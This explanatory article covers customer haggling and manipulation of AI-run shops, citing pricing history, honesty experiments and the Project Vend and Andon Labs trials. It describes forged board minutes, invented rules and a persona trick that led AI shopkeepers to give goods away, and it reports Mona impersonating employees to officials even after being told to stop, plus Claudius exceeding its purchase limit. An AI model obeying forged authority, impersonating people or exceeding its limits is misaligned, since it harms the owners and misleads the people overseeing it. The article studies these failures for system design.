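# Why customers haggle with and try to trick AI shopkeepers, and how to design sales systems that withstand it

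## How asking for a lower price works, and what software changes

An AI shopkeeper is an AI system that talks to customers and can itself set prices, grant discounts or agree to sales. Today's AI shopkeepers run on language models, which are AI systems that read and write text, and customers usually type to them. Some customers ask for discounts, tell the system false stories or pose as people with authority over it, which few of them would try on a cashier. They do this partly because of how people feel about machines and partly because of how language models respond to pressure, but much of it depends on what the seller is able to do.

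Vending machines and self-checkouts cannot hold a conversation or change a price while serving a customer. People steal from these machines but do not bargain with them, because they cannot ask for a lower price and the machine could not grant one. A supermarket cashier can talk but usually has little power to change the price. The till supplies it, and the cashier can at most apply a coupon or call a manager. An AI shopkeeper can both talk and change the price, so in that respect it is more like a market trader or the owner of a small jewellery shop than a cashier.

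An AI shopkeeper differs from a cashier both in being a machine and in being able to negotiate. Some of what looks like a special readiness to exploit machines may therefore be how people ordinarily treat a seller who can lower the price.

### How a language model becomes a shopkeeper

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has described in detail how a general-purpose model was turned into a shopkeeper. In 2025 it worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model had a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions, and tools for searching the web for products, contacting wholesalers and requesting physical labour by email, and changing prices at the checkout. It could also keep notes on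 balances and cash flow, because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text a language model can process at a time. Customers wrote to it over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Engineers call such instructions, tools, records and checks the scaffolding around a model.

In a typical system of this kind, software sends the model each customer's message along with the instructions and the recent conversation. The model then writes either a reply or a command that the software carries out using one of the tools. This means the model that receives the message "could you do it for eight dollars?" can also change the checkout price to match. Unless the builders add a check, it can do so without a manager's approval or a pricing rule to limit the discount. In Anthropic's shop, customers persuaded the model to issue numerous discount codes.

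### How posted prices replaced haggling

Shops once worked in much the same way, with people instead of software. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, buyers and sellers in most of the world settled most prices by bargaining, according to Akbari (2023), in *Innovation in Pricing Mechanisms*, a history of pricing in five countries. Posted prices, fixed in advance and the same for every customer, existed earlier but were uncommon. The Quaker leader George Fox urged them on merchants among his followers in the 1650s because he thought it immoral to charge people different amounts, and some of the merchants' customers were furious at losing the chance to haggle. In the United States, *One-Price Policy among Antebellum Country Stores* (Norris, 1962) found standard prices for many basic goods in some country stores long before the Civil War. Large dry-goods and department stores made the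 practice general. A. T. Stewart's had adopted it by 1846, followed by R. H. Macy's and John Wanamaker's, and Wanamaker's popularised the price tag.

Store owners moved to fixed prices partly because they doubted hired clerks' skill at bargaining and their own ability to supervise the clerks. An owner who serves every customer knows what each sale is worth. Akbari explains that the owner loses control of the price once clerks do the selling, and that a fixed price restores it. Vicki Howard makes a similar point in a history of the American department store, quoted in *Bargaining at Retail Stores* (Shelegia and Sherman, 2019): haggling called for "surveillance on the part of the owner", while set prices let merchants hire inexperienced clerks and pay less for labour. The pricing scholar Robert Phillips told Public Radio East (2015) that Macy and Wanamaker no longer had to train new staff as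 expert hagglers. Akbari's argument about control also draws on Phillips, so the three accounts come from only two independent sources.

Several of the pioneers were also devout and regarded a single price as honest dealing. In *The Beginnings of the Money-Back Guarantee*, a study of merchants in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, Tonning (1956) argues that charging everyone the same price became essential there once such guarantees had spread, presumably because refunds are awkward when customers have paid different amounts. Customers also distrusted clerks. In *Honest Weights and Full Measures?*, Erickson describes popular texts from before the Civil War that depicted shopkeepers and their clerks as fundamentally dishonest and taught shoppers to expect a contest.

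With posted prices, store owners set prices in advance instead of leaving them to clerks. An owner who gives an AI shopkeeper discretion over prices is delegating that decision again, and again faces the problems of training and supervising the seller.

Staff in much of retail never entirely lost the discretion to lower prices. In December 2013 and early January 2014, Shelegia and Sherman sent 12 trained testers into nearly 300 Vienna shops selling clothes, shoes, jewellery, household items and other goods. Each tester showed interest in a product and asked for a discount without naming a figure, usually finishing within a minute. Staff agreed in 303 of 751 cases, about 40%, and the median reduction was 10%. Employees consulted a manager only six times, and the manager agreed every time. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated the chance of a discount at 27% in firms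 with more than five shops and 46% in smaller ones. They attribute the gap mainly to the difficulty of monitoring staff across a large firm. They left out shops that mainly sell food, so the results provide little evidence about supermarket cashiers.

### When a customer asks

Although asking worked 40% of the time, only about 6% of the customers whom Shelegia and Sherman surveyed at the exits of the same shops had asked. A simple model helps to explain the gap. A customer asks for a discount when

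p × g > c

where p is the chance that the request succeeds, g is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of asking. The cost of asking includes everything the customer gives up or suffers by making the request: embarrassment, guilt, time, and the risk that someone catches a lie or remembers the person who told it. What counts is p as the customer judges it, which may be far from the true rate.

In Vienna, when staff gave a discount, it averaged €25. With a 40% success rate, the expected gain from asking was about €10 for a minute's conversation. Some of the 94% who didn't ask had presumably found nothing they wanted to buy. The rest either thought their chances were much worse than they were or preferred giving up an expected €10 to asking.

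An AI shopkeeper might change whether a customer asks for a discount, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the discount is $10. With a human clerk, the customer puts the chance of success at 0.10 and the cost of asking at $2, so the expected gain is 0.10 × $10 − $2 = −$1, and the customer doesn't ask. With an AI shopkeeper, the customer puts the chance at 0.30 and the cost at $0.20, so the expected gain is 0.30 × $10 − $0.20 = $2.80, and the customer asks.

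| Expected result of asking for $10 off | Cost of asking $2 | Cost of asking $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success 0.10 | −$1.00 | +$0.80 |
| Chance of success 0.30 | +$1.00 | +$2.80 |

Either change is enough by itself to make customers ask more often. They will ask a machine that gives way more often than a clerk, even if they feel just as embarrassed, and they will ask one they expect to be as strict as a clerk if asking causes almost no embarrassment. A shop therefore can't tell from a rise in requests alone which change caused it. This matters because the shop can lower p by making its system firmer, while c depends largely on how the customer feels.

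The model covers only one attempt, but a customer can often try again with little extra effort after a machine refuses. It also counts only money as gain, though some people enjoy bargaining and others want to see what a machine will do. For them, g is positive even if the discount is worthless.

In *Meet Me Halfway*, Zhang, Manchanda and Chu (2016) estimated c for real shoppers, using a survey of buyers' intentions and expectations and records of 39,625 mobile-phone purchases on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace where buyers can bargain with human sellers by text chat. In their model, as in the one above, a buyer first compares the expected results of bargaining and not bargaining. The estimated cost of bargaining averaged 9 yuan, then about $1.50, with provincial averages from 3 to 16 yuan.

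Most of that cost may be time. Zhang, Manchanda and Chu's *Online Appendix to "Meet Me Halfway"* also examines 306 chats with one small seller of camera accessories. Chats lasted about ten minutes longer when the buyer bargained over price. At the median Chinese wage of the period, ten minutes was worth 10 yuan, slightly more than the whole estimated cost. Evidence from one seller is thin, but if the pattern holds more widely, a machine that answers in seconds would lower the cost of asking even for customers who feel no embarrassment.

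Embarrassment enters mainly when the seller says no. The later version of the study, which appeared in 2021 as *Meet Me Halfway*, separates the cost of starting to bargain from a "loss-of-face cost". To measure the second, the researchers asked survey respondents to imagine that a seller had refused, after long bargaining, to go below 1,510 yuan for a phone. An otherwise identical seller offered the same phone for between 1 and 100 yuan more. Anyone who chose the dearer seller was in effect paying not to go back to the first. With s for the cost of starting and f for the loss of face after a refusal, the cost of asking becomes

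c = s + (1 − p) × f

A seller who rarely refuses thus encourages requests twice over, by raising the expected gain and by sparing customers the embarrassment.

The same chats suggest that typing may affect how often people bargain as much as dealing with a machine does. Buyers bargained in 145 of the 306 chats (47%), over the price in 98 and over other terms, such as shipping, in 47. The seller gave 61 of these buyers a discount. The bargaining rate was far higher than Vienna's 6%, and the seller was human. The comparison is loose, because bargaining is an accepted custom on Taobao and people who open a chat have already decided to talk. Still, an AI shopkeeper that works by text would probably get more requests than a person at a counter, even if customers felt the same about both.

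### What would have to be true

The common complaint that customers take advantage of AI shopkeepers combines separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **Customers try more.** Testing this means counting everyone who dealt with the seller, including those who paid the price without comment. Stories about a machine that gave something away leave those people out.
- **The machine grants more.** Here the same request has to go to a machine and to a person with the same powers. A comparison with a cashier who cannot change the price proves only that discretion matters.
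- **Human staff would have stopped it.** The Vienna results weaken this claim for modest discounts, since clerks there gave one in two cases out of five without hearing any story at all. They do not settle it for larger concessions. A jeweller who takes 10% off a necklace might still refuse to sell it below cost.

The share of takings a shop loses to haggling is roughly the share of customers who ask, multiplied by their success rate and the average reduction. If 6% of customers ask, 40% of those succeed and the average reduction is 10%, the shop loses about 0.24% of its takings. If every customer asked and the staff were equally lenient, it would lose about 4%. These are rough estimates from the Vienna averages, but they show how much a lenient seller depends on customers' reluctance to ask.

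A shop in that position would probably raise its posted prices to make room for the discounts. Zhang and colleagues simulated the opposite change, a ban on bargaining across Taobao, and found that posted prices fell by 1.1% while the average price buyers paid stayed about the same. So where bargaining is common, customers who never ask for a discount pay slightly more, which funds discounts for those who do.

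### Haggling, lying and attacking the software

In honest haggling, the customer asks for a better price, makes an offer or gives a true reason. Buyers in 16 of the Taobao chats, for instance, pointed out that they were returning customers. A false claim uses an invented reason, such as past loyalty, a rival's lower price or a manager's permission. A lie meant to get a seller to break a rule is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into breaking a rule, for example with a false identity or a forged document. Honest and false claims can use the same words, so a seller who hears "I've bought from you before" needs a record of past sales to tell whether it is true.

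An attack on the software exploits the fact that a language model receives both the owner's instructions and the customer's messages as text. A customer can format a message to look like an instruction from the owner and hope the model obeys it. Reading the same words aloud to a cashier would only confuse them. A forged letter from head office might deceive either a cashier or a model, so it belongs with the false claims even when it is sent to a model.

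Different ways of seeking a lower price put different burdens on the customer. An honest haggler spends some time and risks some embarrassment. A liar may also feel guilty and has to worry about being caught. An attack on the software takes technical knowledge to invent but very little to copy.

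## What customers have done to AI shopkeepers

Most public evidence about how customers treat AI shopkeepers comes from shops that Andon Labs set up in 2025 and 2026. The first customers were Anthropic's employees, then journalists at the Wall Street Journal, then the general public. The employees and the journalists talked their shopkeepers into giving goods away. Reports from the shops open to the public describe very little of this, though those shops have had few customers.

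### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic's employees were atypical shoppers. Anthropic wrote that when they could chat with the AI, which the company nicknamed Claudius, they "immediately tried to get it to misbehave". The shop was an experiment in their own lunchroom, and when an attempt failed, they lost little more than the time it took to type a message.

Simple pleading often worked. Claudius gave out discount codes, and it let many other customers lower the prices it had already quoted them just by pointing to those codes. It also gave some goods away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. Tungsten is a very dense and fairly expensive metal, and one employee's joking request for a cube of it had started a run of orders for similar objects.

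Claudius also offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, which lowered the price for nearly all its customers. At 25% off, a shop loses money on anything it has marked up by less than a third. When one employee pointed out that employees made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, having agreed both with the customers who wanted discounts and with the one who argued against them.

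Pressure from customers explains only part of the shop's losses. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them below cost, because it had quoted prices without doing any research. It also missed chances to earn money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Another customer pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, but it didn't change the price.

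Employees could talk Claudius into lowering its prices, but it turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances.

### Tricks in the second phase

For the second phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools, and added a second AI, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The shop gained a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's account of this phase, suggests that customers kept asking for many favours. Seymour Cash rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many, for a total of at least 900 or so.

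Employees eventually tired of pressing for deals and turned to more elaborate tricks. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Seymour Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and one side would pay the other the difference between the market price and the contract price. The shop would owe the engineer $60 if onions then cost $0.80 a pound, the top of the wholesale range Seymour Cash had found, and the engineer would owe the shop $60 if they cost $0.50.

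The terms were even-handed and the sums small, but the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans contracts of this kind. Both AIs were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. A customer can therefore harm a shop without getting a discount, by drawing it into an unfamiliar kind of deal that the shop would be held responsible for.

Another trick exploited a vote on what to call the new AI chief executive, whose job was to approve or refuse concessions to customers. An employee named Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague falsely told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the AI with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had been elected, which put a customer in charge of concessions.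 The people running the experiment had to take control back.

Claudius was just as ready to believe a report of shoplifting. When an employee claimed to have seen several people taking goods without paying, it planned to message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It dropped the offer when someone else pointed out that it had no authority to hire.

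Some employees tried to profit by buying gold bars below the market price. Anthropic mentions the attempt but no sale. Gold is an attractive target because it has a well-known resale value, so nearly all of any discount is profit. Other employees persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or phrase, which had only entertainment value for them.

The same employees also helped the shop, though they weren't responsible for its profits. They pointed out that the staff discount was foolish, and they alerted it to the law on onions and the illegal wage. A business open to the public can't count on customers to correct its mistakes, especially when the mistakes favour them.

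### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

As the employees' attempts slowed down, Anthropic looked for new testers and offered a machine to the Wall Street Journal. Journalist Joanna Stern agreed in mid-November 2025, and the trial that followed lasted three weeks, according to her account for the newspaper, republished by To Vima. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator bolted to its side and a touch-screen for payment. Claudius had much the same powers as in Anthropic's office and again dealt with customers on Slack. It began with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

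The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from Anthropic's original office shop. It followed its rules strictly while only a handful of colleagues could reach it. Then Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists, and it resisted less as they negotiated. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius responded by declaring a giveaway that was supposed to last a day.

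Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it had broken a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He had made the rule up. When he demanded that it stop charging for goods, it cut every price to zero. Free snacks would not have remedied the violation even if the rule had been real, so a seller could have refused without knowing whether the rule existed.

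Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, although the console costs several times the $80 limit. It also approved the purchase of a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave everything away. It offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes, although the same model had refused orders for sensitive items in Anthropic's office. Within days it had given away nearly all its stock and was more than $1,000 in the red. Stern later returned the console.

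After a week, Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on Sonnet 4.5 and reported to Seymour Cash. For a while it rejected price cuts and special orders. Long then sent Claudius a forged PDF as proof that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a stated purpose besides profit. The PDF listed fun for the newspaper's staff as part of that purpose. She also sent fake minutes of a board meeting that named people in the Slack channel as directors. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

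Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive that was supposed to be a check on Claudius. Seymour Cash discussed the forgery at some length and then accepted it too, and everything became free again. Long had used the forged minutes to take away the chief executive's power to refuse a discount, rather than ask for one and risk a refusal.

The newsroom is a poor guide to ordinary trade, partly because Anthropic had brought in the journalists specifically to look for weaknesses. Its head of stress testing, Logan Graham, praised their eloquence afterwards. He also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers its regular users. The journalists also seem to have gained more from outwitting the seller than from the snacks. The cabinet had no lock or sensors, only a makeshift camera and an expectation that people would pay, so anyone who wanted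 free food could have taken it. Long instead spent hours persuading the machine to give her what she could have picked up in seconds.

Nobody ran a similar cabinet with a human in charge, so we can't tell from the trial which tricks a person would have resisted. A human seller would surely have rejected the Soviet story. The forged minutes are harder to judge, because people sometimes obey documents that appear to come from their superiors. But a person in that newsroom could have walked over to one of the supposed directors and asked whether the minutes were real.

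### The shops open to the public

Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a small gift shop in San Francisco, in April 2026. It gave an AI called Luna, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a budget of $100,000 and instructions to make a profit (The Star, *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?*, 2026). Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and manages the staff. The shop's two workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026).

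The shop might seem suited to haggling, because its goods have no price tags and Luna, the AI manager, has full discretion over prices. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reports that the staff apparently don't know the prices either. Customers pick up a telephone handset beside the checkout, tell Luna what they have chosen and hear what it costs.

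Even so, only one successful bargain stands out in the published reports. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that a customer offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, and Luna agreed to a free sweatshirt. A reporter who later tried the same approach got nothing. The customer's offer may have been honest, and publicity can be worth more to a new shop than a sweatshirt. But anyone can promise publicity, and its value is hard to judge. The Journal's machine had bought its PlayStation on similar grounds.

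The shop's setup probably discourages the kind of campaign that the journalists ran, even though the seller is a machine. Human attendants greet visitors and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), so anyone who tells Luna a made-up story may have to tell it aloud in front of a person. A caller can't send a forged PDF by phone or continue an argument over several days between other tasks.

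The staff don't take over the sale, however. When a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, tried to buy a can of Olipop, a soft drink, the clerk told him to pick up the telephone. Luna misheard the name and said the shop didn't sell lollipops. After the reporter corrected it, Luna put the sale through and he tapped his card to pay. The clerk told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that he almost feels he is running the shop himself while an AI keeps a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which also quotes the SFGate article. If he is right, customers may treat Andon Market like an ordinary shop with an odd checkout.

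Stories are also scarce because the shop has few customers. The SFGate reporter found it empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. When IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk an hour into his shift, two people had come in, and both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing. Luna gave a more hopeful account in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening. It reported growing revenue and said the human staff brought a warmth it could not reproduce through a screen. It also acknowledged that some visitors came out of curiosity about the AI. The post is publicity for the shop, but later reports agree on this last point.

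By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* had reported early losses of about $13,000 and rent of $7,500 a month. Five months' rent, $37,500, would explain nearly all of the decline if it comes out of Luna's budget. SFGate's reporter wrote that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the AI. Neither account attributes the decline to customers who talked the price down. The clearest report of someone taking advantage of the shop concerns an employee, whom Luna dismissed in August for being late, leaving the shop unattended and charging snacks to its credit card.

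The Stockholm café, which Andon Labs opened in mid-April 2026, keeps the AI further from its customers. An AI called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, hires the staff and orders the supplies, while baristas serve at the counter (Euronews, 2026). Customers can order from Mona or from an employee, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, and they can talk to Mona on a telephone in one corner. They can therefore buy a coffee without dealing with the AI, and they have little chance to haggle with a barista who sells from a menu that Mona has drawn up.

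Reports on the café have focused on Mona's own mistakes. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona had spent some of the money on 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, which the baristas put on display. The most striking deception in that account was by Mona, which wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it wrote again under another employee's name.

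Andon Labs calls the café a controlled test rather than a commercial venture. The company's founder, Lukas Petersson, was more confident about the office machines. He told Fortune in June that they now ran so well that they were boring. In September the company released an early version of Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. If many people use it, there should soon be evidence from shops that Andon Labs does not run.

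Andon Market differed from the newsroom in several ways that could each explain why it was quieter. The model was newer, customers spoke instead of typing, a clerk stood nearby, and nobody had invited visitors to break the system. The quiet in the public shops therefore doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Developers have since replaced the models from the 2025 trials, so a particular trick that worked then may fail now.

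### The tactics, sorted by kind

Customers in these shops relied on a fairly small number of approaches, often several at once.

| Tactic | What customers did | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Plain asking | Asked Claudius for discounts and free items | Discount codes, chips, a tungsten cube |
| Offering something in return | Promised Luna a video about the shop | A free sweatshirt the first time, a refusal the second |
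| Claimed status | Reported the votes of a whole department | A customer as chief executive |
| Forged authority | Invented a company rule, a corporate charter and board minutes | All prices cut to zero, on two occasions |
| Appeals to principle | Invoked other customers' discounts, communism and a duty to provide fun | Lower quotes and a giveaway |
| Persistence | Kept up one line of argument for more than 140 messages | The same giveaway |
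| Hardship stories | None reported | – |

Customers can get discounts without lying. As far as Anthropic's account shows, most of the employees who got discounts in the first phase simply pressed for them, so detecting every false statement would have done little to protect that shop. Even claims of status are not always false. The people who received the 25% staff discount really were staff, and the mistake was in the shop's policy.

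Faking authority did the most damage because it changed the rules for every customer. A discount code loses a shop money when someone uses it, while a false instruction to stop charging loses money on every item taken until somebody notices. The journalists could get Claudius to stop charging through an ordinary chat because it could reset all its prices at once.

Customers appealed to principle in different ways. A customer who points out that a colleague paid less is making an argument about fairness that any shop assistant would recognise. Long instead used a story about the Soviet Union to change what the AI took itself to be, then appealed to the principles that went with its new identity. No customer could do that to a human clerk, who knows where the shop is and what year it is. Although Long used only conversation, this is closer to an attack on the software than to an ordinary lie.

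The absence of hardship stories is a little surprising, since they take no preparation. Colleagues playing a game over snacks may have seen no need for them, and some people may feel worse about inventing an illness than a board meeting. Customers spending their own money in a public shop could well behave differently.

Persistence made other tactics more effective. Long's first deception took hours of conversation, and Claudius kept answering. A human clerk would probably have ended the discussion long before the hundredth message, if only to serve other customers.

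## Why people are less honest with a machine than with a clerk

In most experiments that compare the two, people are more willing to deceive a machine than a person, or to keep money that a machine gave them by mistake. The best evidence comes from a task with real money at stake, in which people cheated about three times as much when they did not report their results to a person. The gap is smaller in imagined shopping situations, and researchers disagree about its cause.

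A lie adds to the cost of asking. Roughly,

cost of a lie = time + expected guilt + embarrassment + (chance of detection × penalty)

Customers may feel less guilt and embarrassment about lying when no person is there to judge them. Their chance of being caught could rise or fall, because a machine may check records more thoroughly than a clerk but miss signs of nervousness. It matters which of these changes, because a shop can check customers' claims against its records but can't easily make them feel guilty about deceiving software.

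### Cheating for real money

In 2013 and 2014, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche asked students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times, usually at home, and report the results (*Honesty in the Digital Age*, 2018). Each winning toss paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2, and nobody could prove that a particular student had lied. Some students reported to a researcher on a Skype voice call, while others filled in an online form.

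Honest students would win half their tosses on average, so the researchers could estimate how much each group cheated. If w is the share of tosses that a group reports as wins, and nobody hides a win, then the share of losing tosses that the group misreports is

m = 2w − 1

Callers reported winning about 54% of the time, which makes m about 8%. Students using the form reported about 62%, which makes it 23%.

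A call involves both a person and speech, while a form involves neither, so the researchers also tested each feature separately. When students typed their results to a researcher in a live chat, m was 12%, not reliably different from the calls. When they phoned an automated line that played recordings of the researchers' voices, m was 20%, close to the form. A person's presence therefore mattered much more than whether students spoke or typed. This makes it less likely that Andon Market has been quiet just because customers speak to its AI. But the automated line could only play recordings, and a language model that responds to what people say may feel more like a person.

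However the students reported, the researchers knew their names and a person handled the payments. The difference was whether someone was there to receive the report. So a notice that staff may read the chat later might deter less dishonesty than a shop would hope.

The size of the lies suggests that students cared how they looked. If everyone had been honest, about 5.5% would have reported eight or more wins. Among students reporting to a person, 8.4% claimed that many, compared with 20.9% of those reporting to a machine. Claims of six or seven wins, which look less suspicious, were about equally common in both groups.

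In a second experiment, new students did the task once and then chose between a call and the form for another round. About half chose each, but each extra win a student had claimed in the first round raised the chance of choosing the form by about 4 percentage points. If a shop offers both a clerk and an AI, its less honest customers might likewise choose the AI more often. Comparing the AI's customers with the clerk's would then exaggerate how much the machine itself makes people less honest.

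### Guilt, judgement, face and disengagement

One explanation is anticipatory guilt, the guilt a person expects to feel after doing something wrong. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found in four studies that people expected less guilt, and were more willing to behave unethically, when they dealt with an AI or a robot than with a person. The researchers ruled out the machine's perceived warmth, competence and ability to detect wrongdoing as explanations. Guilt usually involves harm to somebody, and software has nothing to lose, whereas a customer may picture a clerk having to explain a shortfall.

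Another factor is perceived social judgement, a customer's sense that whoever serves them can form a moral opinion of them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI identity disclosure on consumer unethical behavior*, found that customers who learned they were dealing with an AI were less honest than customers who did not, and traced this to a weaker sense of being judged. Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, apply the same idea to the difference between AI and human staff. They suggest that feeling judged may lead to guilt, because people who feel judged start to measure their conduct against their own standards.

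Loss of face is narrower than either. It is embarrassment in front of someone else, and people can feel it without having done anything wrong. The Taobao study described earlier estimated what buyers would pay to avoid it. Loss of face is hard to separate from perceived judgement, because researchers measure judgement by asking customers whether they would worry that whoever serves them thinks badly of them. An honest customer who fears seeming cheap could say yes as readily as a liar.

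People can also persuade themselves that an act isn't wrong, for instance by deciding that the company deserves it. Psychologists call this moral disengagement. In *Unethical consumer behavior following artificial intelligence agent encounters*, Lei, Xie and Peng (2025) ran one field study and four experiments with imagined situations, and found that customers were more likely to behave unethically towards an AI presented as a servant than one presented as a partner. They attribute this to moral disengagement. Because both were machines, the comparison can't show why people treat machines and humans differently. Espartel and colleagues tested whether disengagement explains that difference and found no significant support. Other experiments did find that it helps explain why people are more willing to lie to an AI for material gain.

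The dispute is hard to settle because researchers usually ask about feelings and intentions in the same questionnaire. Someone who has decided to keep the money may report little guilt or worry to sound consistent. Research teams also tend to measure the explanation they favour. The abstract of *No one is watching* lists anticipatory guilt among the explanations its results count against, but none of its experiments measured guilt.

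### The laptop discount experiments

Espartel and colleagues ran a pilot and three experiments with people in the UK. In the pilot, participants read about Sam, whose suitcase had gone missing with belongings worth £500. A friend told Sam that the company didn't check claims and had paid him double his own loss. Participants then guessed how much Sam would claim, up to a limit of £1,500. On average, they guessed £726 if an employee handled the claim (£226 more than the loss) and £807 if an AI did (£307 more). Asking about Sam probably made participants franker, but it measured what they expected of someone else.

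In the other experiments, participants imagined buying a £1,000 laptop with a 10% coupon. On the customer service chat, either an employee called Alex or a chatbot applied a 30% discount by mistake. Participants could report the error or say nothing and keep the extra £200.

| Experiment | People | What it measured | Human | AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 94 | Sam's expected claim | £726 | £807 | 0.042 |
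| Study 1 | 128 | Willingness to keep the £200 | 4.74 | 5.41 | 0.048 |
| Study 2 | 241 | Willingness to keep the £200 | 5.87 | 6.56 | 0.034 |
| Study 3 | 196 | Willingness to keep the £200 | 4.46 | 4.94 | 0.070 |

The last column gives the probability, p, of a gap at least this large if it made no difference who served the customer. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. All four gaps are in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real difference. But three of the p-values are only just below 0.05 and the fourth is above it, whereas studies large enough to detect an effect reliably would usually produce some much smaller values. The gaps are also modest, since whether a human or an AI served the customer accounts for only about 2% to 4% of the variation in people's answers.

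Study 2 has a further problem. The paper states that people answered on a scale from 1 to 7, but it prints standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread, of 2.53 for the AI and 2.44 for the human. An average near the top of a scale leaves little room for spread. With an average of M, the standard deviation can't be noticeably larger than

√((7 − M) × (M − 1))

On the scale the paper states, the standard deviation can be at most about 1.56 for the AI's average of 6.56 and 2.35 for the human's 5.87, so the printed figures are impossible. The paper's test result roughly fits them, though, which suggests that people answered on a longer scale than the paper states. Until the researchers explain the discrepancy, Study 2 deserves little weight.

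The willingness score also measures more than willingness. Only one of the three statements the paper lists for it is about what the participant would do. The other two are about whether keeping the money would be acceptable and whether most people would keep it.

The two versions of the story also differed in how the customer was treated. Alex "responded personally" and apologised for the inconvenience, while the chatbot followed an automated protocol. Some participants may have wanted to repay Alex's courtesy, or worried that Alex would get into trouble over the mistake.

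Perceived judgement may explain only about half of the gap in Study 1, since it accounted for 0.35 of the 0.67 points. The paper concludes that it explains the whole gap because the remaining 0.31 was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 128 people couldn't show that the remainder was zero.

Study 2 also tested whether the risk of detection matters. Some participants read that nobody audited the shop's discounts, and others that weekly audits would catch any mistake. The audit information alone barely changed the gap between AI and human. The researchers found an effect only when they also considered how much each person cared about being moral. Perceived judgement then mattered most among people who cared little and expected no audit, but that result was barely significant.

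In Study 3, some participants first wrote about a time when they had worried about being judged, and the rest described an ordinary day. Writing about judgement did not make people feel more judged by either the chatbot or Alex, the human. For the chatbot, the average was 1.41 out of 7 after writing about judgement and 1.65 after describing an ordinary day. For Alex, the averages were 3.07 and 3.16. Espartel and colleagues infer that the feeling depends on whether the listener seems able to judge, so reminders can't restore it. But the exercise also failed with Alex, so its failure with the chatbot isn't evidence of anything specific to machines.

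In Study 3, participants also had to choose outright between keeping the £200 and reporting the error. Whether they were dealing with a human or an AI made no significant difference to their choice (p = 0.43). This choice was the closest the experiments came to measuring behaviour, though it was still imaginary.

### What self-checkouts add

A self-checkout removes the cashier but can't negotiate prices, so if people are less honest there, the hope of bargaining can't be the reason.

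An earlier retail experiment, which Espartel and colleagues cite, compared three kinds of checkout. Its 303 participants imagined leaving a shop and noticing that they had paid only $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. Their average willingness to report the error was 5.60 out of 7 with a human cashier, 5.03 with an AI checkout and 4.48 with a self-checkout. Participants thought the shop was about equally likely to discover the error in each case, so the risk of detection doesn't explain the difference. Expected guilt was also highest with the cashier and did not differ reliably between the two machines.

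If these answers reflect behaviour, customers become less honest when a machine replaces the clerk, even if the machine can't bargain. An AI that seems more human than a self-checkout reverses about half of that drop in honesty. A shop that posts its prices and doesn't let its AI give discounts would therefore still face some extra dishonesty.

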